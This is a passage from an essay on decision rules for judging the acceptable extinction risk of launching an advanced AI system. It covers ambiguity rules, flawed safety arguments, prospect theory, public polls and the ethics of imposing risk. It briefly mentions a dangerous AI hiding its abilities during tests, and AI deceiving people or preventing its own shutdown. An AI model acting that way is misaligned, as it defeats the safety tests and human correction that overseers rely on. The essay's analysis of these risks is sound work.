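The common criticism that worst-case rules ignore benefits applies to crude maximin but not to maxmin expected utility. Crude maximin compares only the worst possible outcomes. Any launch could end in extinction, so if the baseline is safe, crude maximin rules out launching however small the risk and however large the gain. Maxmin expected utility applies the ordinary break-even formula to the highest risk estimate you consider plausible. If that estimate is 20%, launching is justified when success is worth more than 1.25.

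The rule's dependence on which estimates you admit is harder to defend, because a single pessimistic estimate can block the launch however many experts disagree. With B = 1.2, under the rule, you should launch if the highest estimate is 16% and refuse if it is 17%. If you admit Roman Yampolskiy's 99%, you should launch only if success is worth more than a hundred times the baseline.

A defender can reply that the set should contain only probabilities you still find credible after hearing the arguments. But then choosing the set becomes most of the task, and the rule doesn't help with that. Klibanoff and colleagues add that a wide set may mean that someone knows little or that they are very cautious, and the model doesn't distinguish the two. If the set contains only what they believe, the rule makes them as cautious as anyone could be.

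The smooth rule avoids this by giving an implausible estimate a small weight instead of letting it determine the decision by itself. But to use the rule, you have to say how strongly you believe each estimate, and if you can do that, you can already calculate an average. A follower of Savage will then ask why the bad possibilities should count again when the average already includes them. Ellsberg imagines a cautious person answering that they would bet pennies on their best guess, but when the stakes are high, they also want to know how badly things could turn out if the guess is wrong. Gilboa and Marinacci give another reason to doubt the average. Savage's axioms require you to have a probability but don't specify which one, and it may not be rational to stake a great deal on an arbitrarily chosen number.

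Denti and Pomatto (2022) later derived the smooth rule from axioms for people who think data could reveal the true odds. That assumption suits a regulator who can watch thousands of small failures, but it is doubtful for extinction, which nobody can observe.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* that people whose dislike of ambiguity leads them to make Ellsberg's choices may also refuse free information. Suppose you follow the maxmin rule and have bet on "black or yellow", which you value at $67. Someone now offers to tell you whether the ball is yellow and let you switch to "red or yellow". If it is yellow, you win either way. If it isn't, you must choose between red and black, and you will switch to red because the urn may contain no black balls. Accepting the information therefore leaves you with "red or yellow", which you value at only $33 today.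 If you foresee this, you should be willing to pay up to $33 not to be told.

A regulator who followed the same rule might turn down a free safety test. Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that such refusals reflect trade-offs that arise naturally when the odds are ambiguous. That makes the refusals easier to understand, but they are still a serious defect in a rule for launching AI, where so much depends on learning whether a system is safe.

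Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people make Ellsberg's choices out of a habit that serves them well when somebody else can manipulate the odds. They consider it a mistake to apply the habit to an urn nobody has rigged. But the habit seems sensible when the company that wants to launch a system also supplies the safety estimate.

### When the reasoning behind an estimate is wrong

Even a single estimate can be less certain than it looks. Suppose engineers present a careful argument that the chance of losing control of a system is one in a million. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, this is the chance of disaster *if the argument is sound*. The overall chance is

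**P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).**

Suppose the chance of a flaw is 1%, and the risk if there is one is 5%. The first product is then about one in a million, and the second is 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000. The overall risk is their sum, which is still about one in 2,000, roughly 500 times what the engineers calculated.

A 1% chance of a serious flaw is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, although lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

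The mistake can also lie in the model or the underlying theory. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, before anyone knew about radioactive heating. No settled theory explains how advanced AI systems come to have goals, so 1% may be too low an estimate of the chance that a safety argument about them is wrong.

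The risk if the argument is flawed is harder to estimate. A reasonable starting point is the risk you would assign to the system without the argument. If that is 5%, an argument can establish a risk of one in a million only if its chance of being flawed is below one in 50,000. Some risk estimates are far lower. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10^−40.

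When an estimate is moderate, a flaw in the argument behind it could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate. If the engineers' figure is 10%, the same correction lowers it to 9.95%. But when an estimate is close to zero, correcting almost any error would raise it. By the same reasoning, doubt about the argument should lower an estimate of 99%.

Ord and colleagues also consider whether their argument would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it is just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel. Even someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong should still put the risk in the example at about one in 20,000.

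If a second, independent safety argument also has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000, and the overall risk falls to about one in 170,000. But two arguments about AI might share an assumption, for instance that a dangerous system can't hide its abilities during tests. If there is a 0.5% chance that a shared assumption undermines both, the risk is still about one in 4,000, and further arguments that rely on that assumption won't reduce it.

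### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In a 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that limited evidence can make the expected loss from a disaster infinite. He called this result the dismal theorem.

Suppose people have to infer from limited data how widely future consumption might vary. The probability of a fall in consumption then declines only slowly as the fall gets larger. The probability that consumption halves n times shrinks as a power of n, such as 1/n^10, while the value of an extra dollar grows exponentially, quadrupling with each halving at γ = 2. The probability times the value is about 0.0001 for ten halvings, 0.1 for twenty and 2,000 for thirty. These products keep growing, so their sum is infinite, and people should be willing to give up any amount of consumption today for one guaranteed dollar after the disaster. More data would make extreme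 falls less likely, but no finite amount of data would make the sum finite.

But thirty halvings would leave people with a billionth of their current consumption, and they would die long before that. William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special assumptions about the probabilities of extreme losses and about utility at very low consumption. If death is only finitely bad, as in Jones's models, the sum is finite too. Weitzman recognised this and introduced a limit related to the value of a statistical life. The answer then depends heavily on where the limit is.

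A possible infinite loss from launching the AI would not settle the decision, because not launching could bring one too, by leaving humanity exposed to wars and pandemics whose effects are also poorly known. Subtracting one infinity from another gives no answer. The theorem does support the weaker point that the worst outcomes can matter more than the central estimate when data are scarce, so L in the break-even formula deserves as much study as p.

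### The precautionary principle

The popular form of the precautionary principle forbids anything that might be dangerous until someone proves it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this rules out every option, including doing nothing. For example, nobody can prove that keeping a potentially life-saving system switched off is safe.

Sunstein defends a narrower principle for catastrophic harms in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). Regulators should consider even unlikely catastrophes, and should often pay something extra to insure against them. If they can't assign probabilities at all, they may choose the option with the least bad worst case. He thinks this makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and the safer option doesn't require giving up a great deal.

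The philosopher Stephen Gardiner sets similar conditions in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), which he adapts from John Rawls. Maximin is reasonable when:

- people have no information about the probabilities, or good reason to distrust what they have;
- they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes they consider are realistic.

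The AI decision meets the last two conditions fairly well. Extinction is unacceptable to nearly everyone, and many AI researchers consider it a realistic possibility. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) likewise argues that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny.

It is less clear whether people are ignorant enough about the probabilities to need crude maximin. They can't give a single figure for the risk, but they have surveys, test results and arguments. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and that people have to use them whenever doing nothing is also an option. Someone who can say that the risk lies between 1% and 30% doesn't need crude maximin, because the maxmin and smooth rules can use that range.

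Whether the condition about gains holds depends on what the system would bring. If it brings only wealth, people with γ = 2 in Jones's model have little to gain, so the condition roughly holds. But it fails for a patient the system might cure.

The cautious option must also be acceptable in itself, and a delay means that some people die who could have been saved. For someone who cares about humanity's survival, caution still has a much better worst case than going ahead. On a person-affecting view, even a permanent ban has a much smaller advantage if the system is the only way to stop ageing, because everyone now alive would also die under the ban, though decades later.

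The baseline may also be more dangerous than it seems. Ellsberg observed that his own rule favours familiar courses of action, and that people may feel confident about familiar risks because they ignore "some treacherous possibilities". Suppose the chance of extinction from other causes is between 1% and 25%, and a successful launch would remove that danger. At the worst credible chance, 25%, the baseline is worth 0.75. Launching at a 20% risk is worth 0.96, so the maxmin rule now favours the launch.

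A temporary pause fits the careful versions of the principle better than a permanent ban, because it loses less of the benefit and gives researchers time to narrow the range of estimates.

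## How people judge small chances of catastrophe

The rules in the last few sections are guides to choosing well, but psychologists have found that people often choose differently in practice. These findings matter because ordinary reactions to risk will shape public decisions about AI, and because several of the arguments above relied on what most people would accept.

### Gains, losses and decision weights

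In expected utility theory, people judge a choice by where it would leave them. In *Prospect theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed that people instead judge it by what they would gain or lose relative to a reference point, usually their present situation. People also dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain (loss aversion), and they multiply each outcome by a "decision weight" that differs from its probability (probability weighting).

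In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) measured these effects by giving 25 graduate students many choices between gambles and certain sums. The median student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the other outcome was a gain of at least about $202.

In another question, students considered a coin toss that would lose them $20 or win them $50. They then named the prize that would make a second toss, with a possible loss of $50, equally attractive. The median answer was $112, so students wanted to win $62 more to make up for a possible loss that was $30 larger. When Tversky and Kahneman added $70 to each of the fixed amounts, so that nobody could lose money, students wanted only $29 more to make up for the same $30 difference. Since $70 hardly changes anyone's total wealth, the curvature of utility for wealth can't explain why the answers differed.

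For a loss with probability p, the decision weight is

**w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ).**

The median δ was 0.69 for losses and 0.61 for gains. For a 1% chance of loss, p^δ is 0.0417 and (1 − p)^δ is 0.9931. Their sum is 1.0348, or 1.0508 when raised to the power 1/0.69. Dividing 0.0417 by 1.0508 gives 0.0397, so people treat a 1% chance of loss as if it were about 4%.

| Chance of loss | Decision weight |
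| --- | --- |
| 1% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 17.0% |
| 50% | 45.4% |
| 90% | 77.5% |
| 99% | 94.5% |

The first percentage point of risk therefore counts for four points, while a rise from 50% to 51% counts for only 0.6.

Tversky and Kahneman claim that their formula fits well only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, which excludes the 1% risk that it weights at 4%. They did test some 1% risks, however. The median student considered a 1% chance of losing $200 as bad as losing $3 for certain, and a 1% chance of losing $400 as bad as losing $14. These answers imply weights of about 2.5% and 5.2%, so 4% is a fair summary. For a one-in-a-million risk, the formula gives a weight 72 times the probability, but nothing in the data supports that. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them completely.

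### What prospect theory predicts for a launch

The system discussed earlier makes the future 10% better if it works and kills everyone if it doesn't. By expected value, the highest acceptable risk is 9.1%. If people's reference point is the future they expect without the system, success is a gain of 0.1 and extinction is a loss of 1. In Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, a gain of x is worth x^0.88 and a loss of x is worth −2.25 × x^0.88. With these values and the probability weights above, people should be indifferent at a risk of about 1.5%. Without probability weighting, the figure would be 5.5%.

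Now suppose people already think of the better future as theirs, perhaps because companies have promised it for years. Not launching is then a certain loss of 0.1, extinction is a loss of 1.1, and success only avoids a loss. The outcomes and probabilities haven't changed, but the predicted limit rises to 5.7%.

Bostrom's surgery comparison and the Russian roulette comparison he rejects have different reference points. The roulette player starts from a healthy life, and the patient from approaching death. In an experiment, students mostly paid to avoid a gamble when the chance of losing money was 10% or less. When the chance was 50% or more, they preferred the gamble to a certain loss in 87% of choices. The comparison someone hears first could therefore change how much risk from AI they accept, even if they learn nothing new about AI.

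These predictions extrapolate from imaginary bets of up to $400 to the end of the world, so their direction is more credible than their size. They also don't show what anyone *should* accept, since prospect theory, unlike Buchak's rule, only describes how people choose.

### Learning the odds from experience

Tversky and Kahneman told their students the odds, but outside the laboratory people often have to learn them from experience. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared the two situations in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). They gave 100 students in Israel choices between pairs of gambles for small amounts of real money. Half the students read the odds. The others saw two buttons, one for each gamble, and could press each as often as they liked to see sample outcomes before choosing which gamble to play for money.

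| Choice (amounts in points) | Took the second option after reading the odds | Took the second option after sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lose 3 for certain, or a 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Win 3 for certain, or an 80% chance of winning 4 | 36% | 88% |
| Win 3 for certain, or a 10% chance of winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| A 25% chance of winning 3, or a 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

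In each row, the students who sampled chose as if the rare event mattered less. In the first row, which is the closest to a catastrophe, most people who read about a 10% chance of a large loss paid to avoid it, while most who had to discover it by sampling took the risk.

One reason is that the students didn't sample much. The median was 15 presses in total across the two buttons, and 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its probability would predict. All 12 students who saw the large loss less often than expected took that gamble, versus 6 of the other 13. The students also gave more weight to recent outcomes. The second half of a student's samples predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. Rare events are seldom among the most recent ones, so this weighting could reduce their influence even after long sampling.

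Craig Fox and Liat Hadar objected that the difference may be sampling error. A student who never saw the large loss doesn't know it exists, so they can't be giving it too little weight. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error is not the whole explanation. The objection matters for understanding how people think, but a person who ignores a danger they've never encountered is exposed to it under either explanation.

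Hertwig and colleagues suggest this helps explain why doctors and parents disagree about vaccines. A parent reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccination. The doctor knows the same figure but has vaccinated many children and probably never seen it happen.

People have never permanently lost control of a powerful AI system, so they may give the risk too much or too little weight, depending on how they learn about it. Someone who reads that experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% has learned about it from a description and may give it too much weight. Someone who has used AI every day for three years without seeing anything terrible happen may give it almost none. An engineer at an AI company has probably both read such estimates and used AI regularly without a catastrophe.

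A record without catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is small. If each of fifty launches had a 1% chance of killing everyone, there would still be a 61% chance of surviving them all. Survivors would see a perfect record however large the risk had been. Hertwig's students could have corrected their mistake by pressing the buttons more often, but nobody can learn how likely extinction is by going through it repeatedly. People can learn from smaller failures if they have similar causes.

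### Ignoring a risk altogether

Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed treating very small probabilities as zero, thought that people regard more than five tosses in a row without a win as practically impossible. The forum post *People neglect small probability events* cites an experiment that tested his idea with the St Petersburg game. In this game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins €1 after one toss, €2 after two, €4 after three, and so on. The experimenters asked people how much they would pay to play versions that stopped after different numbers of tosses.

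Each extra toss adds half a euro to the expected winnings. But people made much the same offers for all versions with probabilities below 1/16 and prizes above €16. Taken at face value, this means they ignored any chance below about 6%.

The 1/16 cut-off can't be a general rule, because Tversky and Kahneman's students gave a 1% chance of loss more weight than it deserved. Kahneman and Tversky also suggest that overweighting small probabilities helps explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. The economist Robin Hanson, whom the post quotes, suspects that people limit how many possibilities they consider at once. In a game with ten possible prizes, they may stop counting after the first few. If he is right, whether someone ignores a 5% chance of disaster depends partly on how many other outcomes they are thinking about, and the cut-off shouldn't be applied to AI.

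Even a well-measured cut-off would only describe a habit and wouldn't justify it.

### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare three outcomes, which Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted for the experiments in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*:

- A: there is no catastrophe;
- B: a catastrophe kills 80% of the world's population;
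- C: a catastrophe kills everyone.

Participants who ranked A best and C worst then said which difference was greater, that between A and B or that between B and C. If only deaths count, the first is four times as great, because B kills 80% of people and C kills the remaining 20% as well. Someone who considers each death equally bad but picks the second difference must think that losing humanity's future is worse than the deaths of 60% of the people alive today. Parfit picked the second but expected most people to pick the first.

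He was right about most people. Schubert and colleagues also gave other participants different versions of the question. The table shows how many of the 1,251 British and 855 American participants picked the second difference, excluding those who ranked the outcomes differently.

| Version | British | American |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original question | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
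| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Among Oxford students, the share rose from 37% for the original question to 77% when the question described a wonderful future. In a small group of people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, the share was already 86% for the original question.

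Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The zebra and sterility versions support the first part, since more people picked the second difference when the immediate harm to people was smaller, although the American result for sterility was not statistically significant. The second part is less certain. The reminder told participants to consider the long term, so some may have changed their answer because they thought the researchers wanted them to. And a person who cares only about people now alive may have thought about the distant future and decided it matters less.

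The 23% and the 77% measure different judgements, because the wonderful future changes what extinction would destroy, so the second figure doesn't correct the first. The 77% does show that many people care about humanity's future if they expect it to be good. This gives some support to the objection that Bostrom's life-expectancy calculation leaves out something people want. But without prompting, most people's judgements are closer to that calculation than to *Astronomical Waste*.

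The experiments can't supply a number for the break-even formula because participants said which difference was greater but not by how much, and none of the outcomes was uncertain.

### How likely extinction must be to come first

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans and 143 Chinese people how likely humans are to go extinct from any cause within about a century. The median answers were 5% in the United States and 15% in China, though the difference could be due to chance. They also asked how likely extinction would have to be for preventing it to become society's very highest priority. The median answers were 30% in the United States and 40% in China.

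The median American in the same study wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on preventing extinction, which is between the 8.1% and 15.8% of GDP from Jones's model. People can want to spend a great deal on preventing a danger without putting it above everything else, so the 30% does not show that they are willing to take a risk that large.

People were more willing to call reducing extinction risk the top priority when they didn't have to compare it with other issues. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction alone, 63% of those Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. When they asked another 251 Americans to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

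A 30% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 2.4 billion expected deaths, which is a lot to require before making prevention the top priority. People may set the threshold this high because of scope insensitivity, the tendency to give similar answers whether thousands or billions of lives are at stake. Coleman and colleagues tested this with another 1,000 Americans. They first asked some of them how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This group then required a median chance of 9.5% for extinction, compared with 20% among people who hadn't considered the city. So thinking about a smaller disaster first made people give more weight to the size of the larger one.

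However, both groups gave extinction about the same priority when they divided limited resources between it and five other issues. A short course in expected-value reasoning didn't change the priorities of another group of Americans either, although most of those who took it could do the calculations. Coleman and colleagues think people's priorities may be fairly fixed and not depend much on the probabilities they state. It is therefore risky to infer people's policy preferences from their probability estimates, or the reverse.

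The estimates also changed easily. In the last experiment, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 12% without the course and 5% with it, although the course contained no information about the danger. In an earlier study that Coleman and colleagues cite, only 3% of participants expected extinction within 100 years. This is compatible with the 5% median, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance this century doesn't expect it to happen by then, but a newspaper could use the two results to support opposite headlines.

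Participants typed a number between 0 and 100. Few people are likely to enter 0.01%, and someone who means "unlikely, but I can't rule it out" may well enter 1% or 5%. This hardly matters when comparing groups, but it matters a lot if the answers are used in a decision where the acceptable risk may be 5%, 1% or one in a million.

### Opinion polls about AI

In April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. Of these, 19% said they were "very" concerned and 27% said "somewhat". Earlier questions in the poll might have alarmed people, so YouGov changed them and asked another 1,000 Americans. The results were almost identical, at 18% and 28%.

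AI came fifth among the nine possible causes of extinction in the second poll. Two thirds of people were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, and as many about world war, while just over half were concerned about pandemics and climate change. But only 43% had said they were concerned about human extinction when YouGov didn't name a cause. Extinction through nuclear weapons can't be more likely than extinction in general, so naming a cause seems to make people more worried. The AI researchers' answers in 2023 were inconsistent in the same way.

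Wording doesn't always matter this much. YouGov tried three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it mentioned only the supporters' fears, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply.

In the preprint *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, Mandel (2023) concluded that experts and the public both considered AI the greatest existential risk. His evidence for the public was a survey of 912 college graduates, who put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%. AI experts put it at 3% and superforecasters at 0.38%. But college graduates aren't the general public, and the ordinary Americans in YouGov's poll were more worried about four other dangers.

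Mandel also used estimates from the forecasting site Metaculus, where users estimated how likely each danger was to be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. They gave AI 41%, nuclear war 33%, biotechnology 27%, climate change or geoengineering 5% and nanotechnology 3%. These add up to 109%, even without natural disasters. Different people answered each question, and those who chose the AI question may have been unusually worried about AI. His ranking of dangers is probably more reliable than the percentages, but both are now three years old.

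Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is a more recent and more detailed survey. The polling firm questioned 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which had called in 2023 for a pause in AI development. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" and then judged possible reasons for and against developing it. The survey found that 58% considered ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop it and 66% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to, so many must have agreed with both.

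When asked what should happen, 30% of adults said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and roughly another third said that developers should first confirm that they can control it and make it safe. Together, these groups made up 64% of adults. Another 16% were happy with normal business development or wanted it as fast as possible. The sponsor's views are a reason to treat these results with care, but the questionnaire described both benefits and risks, and the gap between 64% and 16% is too large for small changes in wording to explain.

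Bryson Gillette also reports that people who know more about AI are more worried. Among those with high knowledge scores, 79% considered possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. But the knowledge test covered whether AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who knew that it can scored higher and also had more reason to worry, so the test may have produced part of the correlation.

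Such opinions can move quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of 89 people who estimated the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment before and after a talk and discussion at the Harvard event in March 2026. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, though the average rose by only about six points and 61% of people didn't change their answer. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

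Nate Soares gave the talk. He is one of the survey's two authors and had co-written a book arguing that AI will kill everyone. People who have just heard a speaker make his case may feel some pressure to agree, even when they answer anonymously. Respondents also had to pick from seven ranges, the lowest being "under 5%". Someone who thought the risk was 4% and someone who thought it was one in a billion had to give the same answer, although they should make very different decisions.

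### Worry and willingness

None of these surveys asked people what chance of catastrophe they would accept in return for stated benefits. We can't infer this from how concerned people are, because worried people may still want to go ahead. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In Bryson Gillette's survey two years later, daily users were among the groups most likely to support unrestricted development, at 39%. Someone who finds a technology powerful has reason both to fear it and to want more of it, although the two surveys polled different people in different years, and frequent users may differ from others in other ways, such as age.

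Someone who demands that an AI system be safe hasn't said how much risk they would accept. One person might call a system safe if its chance of killing everyone is one in a thousand, while another might insist on one in a billion. People also call cars and surgery safe, though both sometimes kill people.

A useful study would have to specify the benefits, what happens if nobody builds the system, and what losing control would mean. It could give each participant a single risk, chosen at random from a range such as one in a million to 20%, and ask whether they would go ahead with building the system. The researchers could then see how quickly support falls as the risk rises, without asking anyone to invent a percentage. Equal support at one in a million and one in a thousand would show that participants weren't responding to the size of the risk.

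Such a study should also vary the reference point, for instance by describing the same launch to some people as a gamble with a healthy life and to others as an operation on a dying patient. If people accepted a risk of at most 1% under one description and 10% under the other, reporting either figure as the risk that the public accepts would be misleading.

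## Taking the risk on behalf of others

Even if a survey found that most people would accept a 5% chance of extinction in return for an end to ageing, that wouldn't show that anyone may impose the risk on everybody else. A patient who agrees to a dangerous operation risks her own life, and she can refuse. A company that launches a system that might kill everyone risks the lives of eight billion people, almost none of whom have had a say.

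### Consent

Requiring everyone's consent would rule out any launch, because one refusal among eight billion people would stop it. Small children and people who don't exist yet can't consent. Requiring consent would also rule out a ban, since a dying patient who wants the system hasn't agreed to wait for it.

We already impose risks on one another without asking. Every driver slightly endangers pedestrians. Most people accept this because the risk is small, they benefit from cars too, and the victims or their families can claim compensation. Launching an AI with a 5% chance of causing extinction might benefit nearly everyone, but the risk isn't small, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

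A weaker standard requires only that the launch be justifiable to each person. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) describes a disagreement among contractualists, the philosophers who hold that rules must pass this test. Some apply it before anyone knows the outcome, so the launch only has to be a good bet for each person. Others apply it afterwards, so the launch must be justifiable even to those who lost. Taken literally, the later test would also rule out driving, since crashes kill some people. The earlier test is more workable, but the same launch can be a good bet for one person and a bad bet for another.

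### Young and old, rich and poor

Suppose success would give everyone another 20 years of life and failure would kill everyone. Someone with 10 years left gains life expectancy at any risk of failure below 67%. The limit is 33% for someone with 40 years left and 22% for a child with 70. At a risk of 30%, a launch raises the average person's life expectancy but lowers the child's. If a launch has to raise everyone's life expectancy, the risk must be below 22%.

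Bostrom doubts that the young have a stronger claim just because they have lived less. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he thinks they have equal claims to it. That seems right, but those two are competing for a scarce treatment, whereas the child in the launch example could lose decades that she would probably have had without the launch.

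In Jones's models, poor people have reason to accept more risk than rich people. Bostrom argues that people in poor countries also have fewer years left to live on average, even though their populations are younger, so poverty and shorter remaining lives both favour an earlier launch.

But a poor person is willing to gamble partly because she is poor. In Jones's year-by-year model, doubling such a person's consumption to the American average lowered the total risk she would accept from 11% to 4%. Others could relieve her poverty without endangering anyone, so it is a better reason to give her money than to risk everyone's life.

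### Choosing for people whose attitudes differ

People can agree about values and probabilities and still differ in how cautious they are. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* gives the example of two medical treatments. One is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years, and the other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years. The second has a slightly smaller expected loss, 1.8 years, but a patient could reasonably choose the first. Someone deciding for the patient might use their own attitude to risk, the patient's attitude, or one fixed attitude for everybody.

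Lara Buchak thinks that if we know a patient's attitude to risk, we have to defer to it when choosing for them. The philosopher Luc Bovens thinks it is reasonable to be more cautious for other people than those people would be for themselves. Experiments don't settle this, since they only show what people do. One review found that people's choices for others had little to do with their predictions of what the others would choose.

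Deferring to people's attitudes to risk is harder when the launch of a single AI system affects eight billion people whose attitudes differ. One proposal is to accept a public risk if a person of average caution would accept it, but many people would then face more risk than they would choose.

*Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak, 2017) builds on a thought experiment used by both the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose rules for their society without knowing which place in it they will have. Choosing a society is therefore like choosing a gamble. In Buchak's example, one policy gives 20% of people a life worth 1, 50% a life worth 4, 29% a life worth 6 and 1% a life worth 7. The other gives everyone a life worth 4.

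Harsanyi assumes that people have an equal chance of being anyone and maximise expected utility, so they choose the first policy, which has the higher average utility (4.01). Rawls assumes that they can't assign probabilities and consider only the worst position, so they choose the second. Under Buchak's risk-weighted rule with r(x) = x², the value of the first policy is only 3.10, so they also choose the second. But unlike Rawls, Buchak allows a large enough gain for the better off to outweigh a small loss for the worst off.

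When we don't know the risk attitudes of the people our choice affects, Buchak proposes that we assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. She considers it unreasonable never to drive for fear of an accident, but admits that nobody can draw the line precisely. For a launch that would make the future 10% better, moving the line from x² to x^10 lowers the highest acceptable chance of losing control from 4.7% to 0.9%.

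*Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) objects that Buchak's method can reject what everyone prefers, as an adapted version of the Allais lottery shows. Suppose 11 people in every 100 are ill. A treatment has a 10/11 chance of doubling the value of their lives and a 1/11 chance of killing them, and it makes the other 89 people 0.5% better off by lowering their medical costs. If everyone has the risk attitude x², each ill person values the treatment at 1.65, compared with 1 for going without it, so all 100 people want it.

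Behind the veil, however, each person has a 10% chance of a life worth 2, an 89% chance of one worth 1.005 and a 1% chance of death. Under the same rule, this gamble is worth 0.995, so people who don't know their place should reject a treatment they would all want if they knew it. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (Weithman, 2025) also rejects the assumption that people should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

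These objections weaken the veil argument more than they weaken the case for caution on behalf of strangers. One can still think that people who gamble with other people's lives need a better justification than people who play safe.

### A tenth of humanity, or a one-in-ten chance for everyone

Under one plan, a fair lottery selects a tenth of the world's population, and those 800 million people die. Under another, there is a 10% chance that everyone dies and a 90% chance that nobody does. Each person has a 10% chance of dying under either plan, and the expected number of deaths is the same. Jones treats the plans as equally bad in his model, but says that people who disagree might justify stricter limits than his.

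Harsanyi's veil of ignorance supports treating the two plans alike, because someone who doesn't know which person they will be faces the same gamble under both. Buchak's rule also treats them alike. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, a 0.9 chance of survival makes both plans worth 0.9² = 0.81 under the risk function r(x) = x².

Harsanyi's other argument doesn't need the veil. He assumes that individuals and society both maximise expected utility, and that society is indifferent between any two plans whenever every individual is. It follows that the value of an outcome for society is a weighted sum of its value for each person. If people care only about their own survival, they are all indifferent between the two plans here, so society should be too.

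This argument is persuasive because avoiding the second plan can put each person at greater risk. A planner who dreads extinction might prefer a lottery that kills 11% of people to a 10% chance that everyone dies. That choice would raise each person's chance of dying from 10% to 11%, and the planner would have to explain to each of them why the increase was worth it.

Fairness is one reason to prefer the plan that risks extinction, because it gives everyone the same fate, whereas the lottery kills 800 million people and spares the rest. Grief is another reason. Someone with 20 close friends and relatives has an 88% chance that at least one of them will die under the lottery, but only a 10% chance under the other plan.

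Counting the loss of future people favours the lottery, since its survivors can have children. Suppose four more generations of the same size would follow ours. A 10% chance of extinction would then mean losing half a generation of lives on average, as many as the certain death of half the people now alive. If a successful AI launch would make life 10% better for the present generation only, counting the four later generations lowers the break-even probability of extinction from 9.1% to 2.0%.

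On a person-affecting view, those later generations don't count. But Harsanyi's argument allows people to have unselfish preferences. If people alive now want humanity to continue, they are no longer indifferent between the plans, and his reasoning can support choosing the lottery.

### Private gains and shared losses

The people who decide on a launch may gain far more from it than everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful launch would bring a company's owners $500 billion, and that extinction would cost them the company's entire value of $1 trillion. A board that considered only these sums would accept an extinction risk of up to 33%. Suppose also that a successful launch would bring the world as a whole $5 trillion, and that each of eight billion lives is valued at only $1 million. The world would then break even at an extinction risk of about 0.06%.

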